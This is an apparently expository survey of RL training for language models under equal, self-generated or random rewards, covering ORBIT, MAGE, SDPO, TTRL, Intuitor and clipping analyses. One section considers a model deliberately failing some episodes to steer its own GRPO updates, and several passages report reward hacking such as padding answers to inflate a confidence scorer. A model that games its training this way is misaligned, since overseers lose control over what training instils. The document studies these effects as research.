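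The reflections mattered more than the record of earlier attempts. On Sokoban, the success rate within three attempts was 56.4% with only the reflections in the prompt, compared with 34.8% with only the earlier attempts. Including both gave a slightly lower rate than the reflections alone. A discount factor of around 0.9 worked better for Minesweeper, while 0.6 worked better for the other two tasks.

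Allowing several trials per episode doesn't remove the problem of equal rewards. If all eight trials of a task fail in every episode, the advantages from the final rewards are zero, just as they would be for 24 separate failures. A second trial helps only if remembering the first failure makes success more likely.

A model could also appear to learn from its attempts when it has only memorized how to play the games it trained on. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, checked for this by training a model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and testing it on two others. Their method, ORBIT, uses GRPO and rewards each trial with the undiscounted number of successes in its three episodes. It doesn't instruct the model to reflect.

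| Success in the third episode, 8B model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Training on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On Mastermind, a code-breaking game in which each guess gives clues about the next, single-episode training lowered the success rate on the third attempt, while ORBIT more than doubled it. After failing the first episode, the ORBIT-trained model visited an average of 4.7 new situations in the second, compared with 4.1 after single-episode training and 1.6 before training. Because ORBIT explored only slightly more than single-episode training, better use of the information gathered probably explains much of the gain.

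*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before. The first episode earns $R_1$, the second earns $R_2-R_1$ and the third earns $R_3-R_2$. Without a discount, these add up to $R_3$, so only the last episode matters and the agent can use the others to experiment. However, the experiments used a discount of 0.6 between episodes, which leaves $R_1$ with a weight of 0.4 in the sum.

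On WebShop, the MAGE agent's success rate rose from 66.4% in the first episode to 100% by the fifth, although it was trained on trials of only three episodes. In the same comparison, LaMer reached 70.3% and GiGPO 79.7%. On Sokoban, MAGE reached 77.3%, LaMer 68.8% and GiGPO 71.9%. Jiang and colleagues had measured 89.1% for LaMer on WebShop, so the size of MAGE's lead probably depends on the setup. When Yang and colleagues replaced the improvement reward with ordinary rewards added across episodes, the agent on WebShop barely improved from one episode to the next.

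### Learning what to practise

All these methods use a later reward in the same trial to credit practice. In *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2020), Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues studied practice that changes the agent's weights. The agent alternates between matches, which have real rewards, and practice sessions, which have none. During practice it trains on rewards from a second network, which the algorithm adjusts so that practice improves the agent's performance in matches.

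Let $\theta'$ be the policy's parameters before a practice session, $\eta$ the parameters of the practice reward, $J^{in}$ the expected practice reward and $J^{ex}$ the expected match reward. The two updates are

$$\theta''=\theta'+\alpha\nabla_{\theta'}J^{in}(\theta'),\qquad \eta'=\eta+\beta\,\nabla_\eta\theta''\,\nabla_{\theta''}J^{ex}(\theta'').$$

The first is ordinary training on the practice reward. The second multiplies the effect a change in the practice reward would have had on the policy by the effect that policy change would have had on the match.

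In a simple test, an agent had to carry rubbish from the left end of a corridor to a bin at the right end, then go back for more. At the start, the learned practice reward was highest towards the right, which taught the agent to reach the bin. After 200 matches the agent could already do that, so the best thing to practise was now the trip back, and the practice reward was highest for returning to the left end empty-handed.

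Rajendran and colleagues then used two video games. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent practised against a wall. In PacMan, it practised in a maze without ghosts. In both games, agents that practised learned faster than agents that played the same number of matches without practising. In Pong, practice was also better than spending the same time on extra matches, perhaps because returning a ball from a wall is an easier way to learn the basic skill. In PacMan, extra matches were better, since the agent can't learn to avoid ghosts in a maze without any.

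Practice with a fixed random reward did very badly, so the benefit didn't come from extra activity alone. The algorithm learned what to practise from the matches. If every match earned the same reward, the match gradient would be zero on average, and the algorithm would have nothing to guide how it adjusted the practice reward. Rajendran and colleagues also say that sparse and delayed match rewards remain difficult.

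### Could a model train itself on purpose?

A capable language model might detect that it is in training and practise a skill so that the update makes the skill permanent. If a blind grader gives a reward of 1 to all eight episodes in a group, and the model practises in four and idles in four, GRPO reinforces neither choice. Without a baseline, the update encourages idling as much as practising, so any drift towards practice is due to chance.

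Deliberately choosing to practise doesn't change this, because the choice is also part of the policy's output and gets the same advantage as a decision to idle. The model may still give a better answer later in the same episode because the practice is in its context, but that benefit ends with the episode.

Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce models that would try this. Some alignment researchers argue that reward changes how a model thinks without necessarily becoming something the model wants. Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the routines for recognizing rubbish and picking it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already there and contributed to the action. A robot that had come to care about rubbish might avoid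 a button that gives free reward, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead. Proofs that a learner will maximize reward don't settle the question, since they typically assume that the learner tries every action many times, which no real robot does.

Others reply that training favours whatever earns more reward. If a grader sometimes overrates answers that merely look good, a model that works out what the grader will reward scores slightly higher than one that just does the task. Over many updates, this should favour reasoning about reward. Limited exploration would keep a model focused on the task only if the reward matched the task almost perfectly in every situation the model met. But a slight advantage in reward may not decide which policy emerges, because regularization and habits formed early in training also have an influence. Part of the disagreement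 is over whether to call reward the model's objective, since both sides accept the same description of the update.

Both arguments depend on rewards that differ between episodes. When the rewards are equal, GRPO reinforces neither the habits that preceded a reward nor the reasoning aimed at earning it. A model that could make the rewards differ could influence its own training. For example, if it could solve a task whenever it chose, it could fail on purpose in the episodes where it idled and succeed in those where it practised, and GRPO would reinforce the practice. The model can't do this when the grader always gives the same score.

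### Moving the benefit of practice into the weights

Even with useful rewards, practice has the same drawback as a hint. A policy gradient strengthens what the model writes after practising, which may do little to improve its answers without practice. Self-distillation addresses this directly by training the model to answer without the practice in its prompt.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. The model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message from running its program. The same model then acts as its own teacher. With the feedback in the prompt, it goes through the original answer and computes how likely it would now be to write each possible next token. It doesn't write a new answer, so this step is fast. The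 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The second distribution belongs to the teacher, and the software treats it as fixed during the update. Reducing this loss is equivalent to a policy gradient whose advantages are the same log-ratios as in the retrospective method, with the feedback in place of the advice.

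Suppose practice on the small problem takes the place of $f$ and raises the probability of subtracting the overlap from 0.2 to 0.8. Subtracting then has an advantage of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and not subtracting has an advantage of −1.39. Neither the loss nor the advantages include the reward, so the update is the same whether all eight answers earned 0 or all eight earned 1.

Self-distillation can teach the model only what remains true outside the episode. In the door example, looking through the window changes the teacher's prediction from 25% for each door to nearly 100% for one door. But the prize moves every episode, so over many episodes the teacher recommends each door equally often, and the student still guesses. Self-distillation can teach the model a rule it discovered by practising, such as subtracting the overlap once. Reinforcement learning can teach it to look through the window.

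The main test of SDPO used 131 recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. Hübotter and colleagues also tried averaging the advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same credit. SDPO still beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the feedback itself. Giving each token separate credit improved the result further.

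The experiment most relevant to equal rewards used very hard problems, on which 64 attempts by the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of producing a success. SDPO trained the model on one problem at a time, updating its weights from error messages and failed tests after each batch of 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt without training. On one problem, only SDPO succeeded, after 321 attempts. Every earlier attempt had earned 0, so GRPO would have had nothing to learn from.

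The teacher didn't need to know the solution. On 78% of the hard problems, the untrained model never succeeded even with feedback from one attempt in its prompt. It could apparently still recognize some of its mistakes, and correcting them brought later attempts closer to a solution. But although every attempt earned the same reward, the feedback differed. Error messages contain information from the tests that a model practising without a checker would not have. These experiments are therefore good evidence for learning from feedback when every reward is zero, but weaker evidence for learning from practice that the model devises and judges itself.

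SDPO can also work without error messages, by showing the teacher a successful answer from the same group. This version averaged 70.2% on a set of science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. When every answer in the group fails, there is no successful answer to show the teacher.

### When the practised answers are worse

Self-distillation has no built-in check that the teacher is right. If misleading practice lowered the probability of subtracting the overlap from 0.2 to 0.05, subtracting would get an advantage of −1.39, and training would make the model worse. A blind grader can cause this in SDPO, because the software presents any answer that passes to the teacher as a correct solution. If the grader accepted everything, the software would present 477 as the correct solution to the counting problem, and training on the teacher's feedback would make the model more likely to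 write 477 again.

Training a student to imitate a more accurate teacher can make the student less accurate at first. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this can happen with only three actions. Suppose the first two actions always give the right answer and the third never does. The student chooses them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, so its accuracy is 60%. The teacher chooses them 69.9%, 0.1% and 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 70%. In relative terms, their probabilities differ most for the second action. A natural policy gradient step of size 0.1 towards the teacher cuts the student's probability of choosing that action from 30% to 19%. Some of the lost probability goes to the wrong action, and the student's accuracy falls to 56%.

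The same preference for one solution can reduce variety over a whole training run. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports that when the teacher sees one of the model's own correct answers, training favours the kinds of answer the model already tended to give. Average accuracy matched or exceeded that of reinforcement learning, but extra attempts at a problem helped less, and the models failed on new problems that required different strategies. Losing variety is a particular drawback for a model that still has other problems it has never solved.

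Starting from failed answers brings another difficulty, because the teacher has to predict the next token after a mistake and may continue in the same direction instead of correcting it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested five distillation methods on competition maths, using a separate teacher with fixed weights. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations when training used only problems that the student was failing. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training problems weren't concentrated on failures. SDPO's success on very hard programming problems suggests that specific feedback about an error can help the teacher correct it, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

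Incorrect practice attempts don't always do harm. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model could learn from a teacher that had been given incorrect solutions to maths problems. These solutions were probably near misses, because the model that wrote them had solved each problem at least once. Much of the training signal also came from the teacher's prompt rather than from the solution in it. An improvement after self-distillation therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the practice.

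The model's ability also limits the method. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was presumably less able to learn from feedback in its prompt. Errors can also build up because the student and the teacher share weights. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change as fast as the student, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%, compared with about 50% for a teacher that changed slowly and 48.8% for one that never changed.

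A developer can test whether practice helps before distilling it. The model answers a set of problems with known solutions after practising, without practising, and after reading irrelevant text of the same length. If practice doesn't beat both alternatives, there is no improvement to move into the weights. The test needs a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the distillation needs no reward. If practice does help, the developer should repeat the test during training, because *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) reports that the teacher's signal can get worse late in a run.

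## Letting the model score its own episodes

Self-distillation updates a model without any reward. A developer can also keep GRPO and compute the rewards from the model's own outputs, using a vote among its answers, its confidence, or its checks of its own work. These rewards can differ between answers even when an outside grader scores them all the same or there is no outside grader. Training on them helps only if the differences are related to answer quality.

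### Votes, confidence and self-checks

A majority-vote reward treats the most common final answer in the group as if it were the answer key. If $a_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the reward is

$$r_i=\mathbf{1}\Big[a_i=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a]\Big],$$

which is 1 for attempts that agree with the most common answer and 0 for the rest. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this reward to train models on test questions without seeing the answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning.

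Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards confidence instead. Its score for an answer $y_i$ to a question $x$ is

$$u_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{i,<t})\big),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is high when the model's predictions are far from uniform. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where each has a probability of 0.25 scores 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. GRPO then compares the average scores of the answers in a group, as it would with any other reward. Entropy rewards are similar, but use the negative of the average entropy or the average log-probability of the tokens.

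In a self-check, the same model is given a new prompt to judge whether each finished answer is correct. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Group of eight | Majority vote | Confidence | Accurate self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some right, some wrong | rewards the right answer if it is the most common | favours right answers if the model is surer of them | rewards the right answers |
| All right | no update | favours the most confident answer | no update |
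| All wrong, with different answers | rewards the most common wrong answer | favours the most confident wrong answer | no update |

When every attempt fails, a vote can still give the attempts different rewards, but it can only favour a wrong answer. In the original eight answers to the counting problem, 533 appeared twice and no other number appeared more than once. Each answer of 533 would get an advantage of +1.73, and the near miss of 477 would get −0.58. Self-scoring is better suited to problems that the model sometimes solves but whose grader is missing or can't tell the answers apart.

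### Five votes against three

Suppose five of eight new answers agree. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29.

If the five matching answers are 467, the correct answer, the advantages are exactly what they would be with the answer key. If the five are 533, and the other three are 467, 467 and 477, training makes the two correct answers less likely.

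*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when this continues. If each round of training includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the policy at the start of the round, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, though a real update goes only part of the way. If the odds start at 5 to 3 and double each round, the model soon gives the majority answer almost every time.

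| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the majority answer | 63% | 77% | 87% | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Chance that all eight answers agree | 2% | 12% | 33% | 56% | 74% | 86% |

Once all eight answers agree, the rewards are all the same again and learning on this problem stops, whether the model has settled on 467 or 533. He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 as long as it remains the majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proof.

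Settling on 533 also makes the problem harder to fix later. If the correct answer, 467, keeps two-thirds of the probability not on 533, its probability falls from 25% to 1.2% in five rounds. If a developer then finds the answer key, only 9% of groups of eight answers would include a correct one, compared with 90% at the start.

### Early gains

This calculation treats each problem separately, so it understates how useful the method has been in practice. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Their tests included AIME 2024 (30 problems), two other maths benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

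| Accuracy before → after | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

The models trained on the same questions that they then answered, but training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others.

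Zuo and colleagues partly attribute the gains to what they call lucky hits, where a reward is correct even though the vote is wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those from the answer key. Most answers were wrong in different ways, so they disagreed with the vote and correctly earned 0. This percentage can be misleading, though. For the original eight answers to the counting problem, six rewards would match the answer key, but the key would give all eight answers 0 and cause no update, while the vote would reinforce 533.

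Confidence rewards also worked at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on maths and programming.

| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with the answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO with votes | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
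| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Some early gains come from learning to put answers in the required format. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B using its own confidence as the reward and counted its correct answers on MATH-500 with and without the required format.

| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the required format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
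| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown of the answers adds up to 261.) A grader that requires the format would show an improvement over the first 20 steps, even though the model solved no more problems. Instruction-tuned models, which already follow formats well, gained little from this training. Format and length may also explain part of the TTRL results. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the earlier answers may have been cut off.

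### When agreement replaces correctness

Longer training often undoes the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and tested it on problems outside the training set. The results matched training with the answer key for two of the three training sets. The third set contained about 17,000 harder problems from the DAPO project. With that set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with the answer key, then collapsed. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

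Always giving the same answer is a very good way for a model to earn votes, because it then always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science problems. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0, and both answers earned the full reward.

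He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all five eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting and Intuitor's confidence score lasted longest, but even with the most stable settings combined, training with votes collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better performance.

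The proof about initial majorities doesn't cover this kind of collapse. A model that answers 0 to everything no longer gives most of its initial majority answers. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a habit that is rewarded on some problems by matching the majority vote can spread to the rest.

### Delaying the collapse

Training on fewer problems can prevent collapse. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat et al. suggest that on a small set, the model's answers to each problem soon all match, so they earn the same reward and the updates stop before the model learns to give one answer to everything. A large set keeps supplying problems on which its answers differ, so the updates continue. Uniform rewards may therefore help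 prevent collapse, even though they also stop learning.

Training collapsed sooner with larger groups of answers. In experiments by He and colleagues, it collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Voting over more answers identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

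Shafayat and colleagues found three other remedies. Stopping training early worked well, and holding out 1% of the training problems, with known answers, was enough to find a good stopping point. Training only on the third of the problems with the strongest initial majorities delayed collapse, as did taking the model's votes once, before training, and keeping them fixed.

Fixing the scorer had the opposite effect with confidence rewards. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to measure confidence, and after about 100 updates the model learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the confidence score while accuracy collapsed. The model can't exploit a fixed list of voted answers this way, because extra text doesn't change whether the final number matches.

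Other methods try to make the votes more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also asks each question in different words, and the accuracy of its votes stayed stable in runs where that of ordinary voting fell sharply. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards only strong majorities and marks some answers as probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole spread of answers, since the correct one may not be the most common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check popular answers against outside evidence.

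*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates bias, where the model consistently prefers a wrong answer, from the random error of a small vote. More samples reduce the random error, but in general only outside supervision can reveal the bias. Its method therefore targets the random error, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

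### Sharpening or new ability?

He et al. argue that training on votes or confidence only reinforces what a model already tends to do. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward. Its most likely answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three of them. On the other 22, the model just became more certain.

Sharpening each problem separately would limit single-attempt accuracy to the accuracy of the initial majority vote. Yet He and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B went well past this limit. Before training, a vote over 1,024 attempts was right on 50.8% of problems, and after training on votes, single attempts were right 68.1% of the time. (The paper says that the problems came from AIME 2024, but the scores after training are the same as those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

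In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain how this can happen. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with 256 problems per update, so a problem's own votes had little effect on its answers. On 82% of the problems where the vote was wrong in the first batch, the combined update still made correct answers more likely. The errors in the updates pointed in different directions and largely cancelled, while the useful parts added up.

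Reward errors don't cancel out if they follow a pattern. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues deliberately made about 20% of the rewards wrong. When the errors were random, the expected update still pointed in the same direction as it did with rewards from the answer key (cosine similarity of about 1). When the errors always penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the similarity fell to 0.29. Answering 0 to every question also produces errors that follow a pattern, which may be why training can go well for hundreds of steps and then collapse.

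The other argument for new ability is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is difficult, but checking that 8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24 takes only a few steps. He and colleagues trained models on 4,000 such puzzles, using each model's checks of its own answers as the reward. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model produced more wrong answers that passed them, but then recovered while its true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters solved just over 60% of new puzzles before training and over 80% after. The untrained base model judged answers less reliably, and training it worked with only one of two checking prompts.

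Three example problems can show which measurements can settle the dispute. The model solves problem A 60% of the time. On problem B, it is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. It never solves problem C.

| Average over the three problems | Before training | Each problem sharpened separately | B also corrected | B and C also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
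| Accuracy on one attempt | 30% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a large vote | 33% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 67% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Accuracy on one attempt rises in every case, so a rise alone doesn't distinguish the cases. If it rises above the accuracy of the initial majority vote, the model has corrected some wrong majorities, as with B. Showing that the model can solve problems previously out of reach, as with C, requires a rise in the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

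There is good evidence that corrections like B happen. Wilson and colleagues tested their model on 66 hard problems outside the training set where its initial vote was wrong. After 20 training steps, the vote was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as they would expect from repeating the vote. But most of the overall gain was in consistency. Across all 500 test problems, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points, while the accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with the answer key raised the vote's accuracy to 84.5%.

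Much of the ability may already be available without changing the weights. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions and vote-based feedback into the prompt. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 from 7.9% to 18.8%, though adding more examples eventually lowered it. The final answer was chosen by a vote over several attempts, which may account for part of the gain.

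Evidence of new solutions like C is much weaker. Wilson and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of update left out the 92 of 256 problems on which the answer key gave every attempt the same reward, including those the model always failed. The model's success rate on new Countdown puzzles rose, but it may have been able to solve those puzzles occasionally before training. Zhao and colleagues' programming results show that training can help with a new kind of task, but in one case a smaller model had scored zero before training because it wrote repetitive nonsense. A stronger test would collect problems that the untrained model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts, leave them out of training, and count how many the trained model solves in the same number of attempts. The grader would need an answer key and should accept right answers in any format.

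## Testing gains made under random rewards

Rewards based on votes or confidence can raise a model's scores, but so can random rewards. Before crediting a gain to a new reward, a developer needs to know how much the same training run would have gained from random rewards.

### Why equal rewards can't serve as the control

A random reward gives each answer 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin. A working grader gives 0 to all eight of the original wrong answers to the counting problem, so GRPO makes no update. A coin might instead give 1 to the answer of 477, the answer of 66, one of the two answers of 533 and one of the two unfinished answers. Those four get advantages of +1 and the other four get −1. The update then reinforces one answer of 533 and penalizes the other, and a second set of tosses could reverse every advantage.

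When a fair coin sets each reward, all eight rewards in a group are equal only 0.8% of the time, so nearly every group produces an update of normal size. The run samples answers, moves the weights and adapts the model to the prompt format, as real training does, but its rewards carry no information about which answers are good. A run with equal rewards could only show the effects of other things, such as weight decay.

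Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that replacing the answer checker with any other would not change a training run with random rewards, if the random draws were the same. Any improvement must come from the model, the prompts and the training procedure.

As with a constant reward, the pushes from coin tosses cancel on average but can still change the model's average behaviour. For a smooth measure of behaviour $f$, such as the probability of a correct answer, Mao and colleagues give the approximation

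$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)\big]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C(\theta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat g$ is the random gradient, $C$ is its covariance and $\nabla^2 f$ describes how $f$ curves.

Suppose a single logistic parameter sets the chance of subtracting the overlap. When the parameter is −2, the chance is 11.9%. A random step of 1 up or down changes the chance to 26.9% or 4.7%, which average 15.8%. When the parameter is +2, the chance is 88.1%, and the same steps bring the average to 84.2%. Random steps therefore help a rare skill on average and hurt a common one. Steps in real training are far smaller, and the effect shrinks with the square of the step size, so it becomes visible only after many updates.

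### What coin tosses did to maths scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards. In the 2026 revision, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave earlier figures of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, so the size of the effect isn't very stable.

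*Spurious Rewards* also reports gains from other poor rewards: 24.6 points from rewarding only wrong answers, and 16.4 from rewarding any answer that contained a box. These rewards are less useful as controls than random ones, because picking out wrong answers requires the answer key, and rewarding boxes teaches the model a format that the test also requires.

The same rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math does and the others don't. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python-like code in about 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. After training with spurious rewards, the share was over 90%. Most of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code. A reward that discouraged Python improved the results of models that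 reason badly in code, such as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

This suggests what the training changed, but not why rewards assigned by coin toss would change it in that direction. The model writes more code, so code gets more of both the rewards and the penalties. *Spurious Rewards* explains that this doesn't favor code, because the expected advantage of every answer is zero.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

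Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the cause. GRPO often makes several updates with one batch of answers. Let $r$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The token's contribution to the objective is

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where $\hat A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the token gets no further push up once $r$ passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it gets no further push down once $r$ drops below 0.8. Pushes back towards the starting probability continue in both cases.

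If the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the two pushes cancel on average while $r$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only the downward push remains, so the average push is −0.5. Below 0.8, it is +0.5. The effect depends on the token's initial probability.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Upper limit | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| Lower limit | 0.68 | 0.04 |
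| Average push above the upper limit | never applies | −0.5 |
| Average push below the lower limit | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the likely token's probability never reaches the upper clipping limit. If it drifts up by chance, clipping doesn't bring it back, but if it drifts down far enough, clipping pushes it up. For the unlikely token, clipping pushes the probability back when it drifts far enough in either direction. Over many updates, this should strengthen whatever the model already tended to write, right or wrong, which in Qwen2.5-Math would include code.

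Clipping does nothing on the first update after sampling, when $r$ is exactly 1. Making only one update per batch therefore tests the explanation, as does removing clipping altogether. Shao and colleagues found little or no average gain with either change, and results varied more from run to run. But Mao and colleagues point out that a few of the runs without clipping did well.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, don't use clipping. RLOO is REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline, and its average update follows the true gradient, which is zero under random rewards. REBEL approximates the natural policy gradient. Accuracy stayed flat with both algorithms under random rewards and rose under correct ones. PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO improved it with one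 random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices) and reduced it with another.

Another experiment used a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, but plain REINFORCE did not. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain this, because each sampled action still has an expected advantage of zero. Clipping is the most obvious remaining explanation. However, a bias towards likely actions doesn't guarantee better maths performance, and two seeds with opposite results provide little evidence about the average effect.

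Chen and colleagues argue that clipping is too weak to matter. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They prove that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The bound is less decisive than it seems because it compares typical sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the larger part has random signs and mostly cancels across answers, while a bias accumulates. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total could match that of the larger part after about 17², or roughly 290, independent answers.

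The experiments are stronger evidence. Several of Chen and colleagues' runs improved without clipping, while some with clipping got worse. Entropy usually rose without clipping and fell with it, so the successful runs can't all have had lower entropy. Clipping made training more stable. Without it, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients became too large.

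### Memorized problems and unfamiliar prompts

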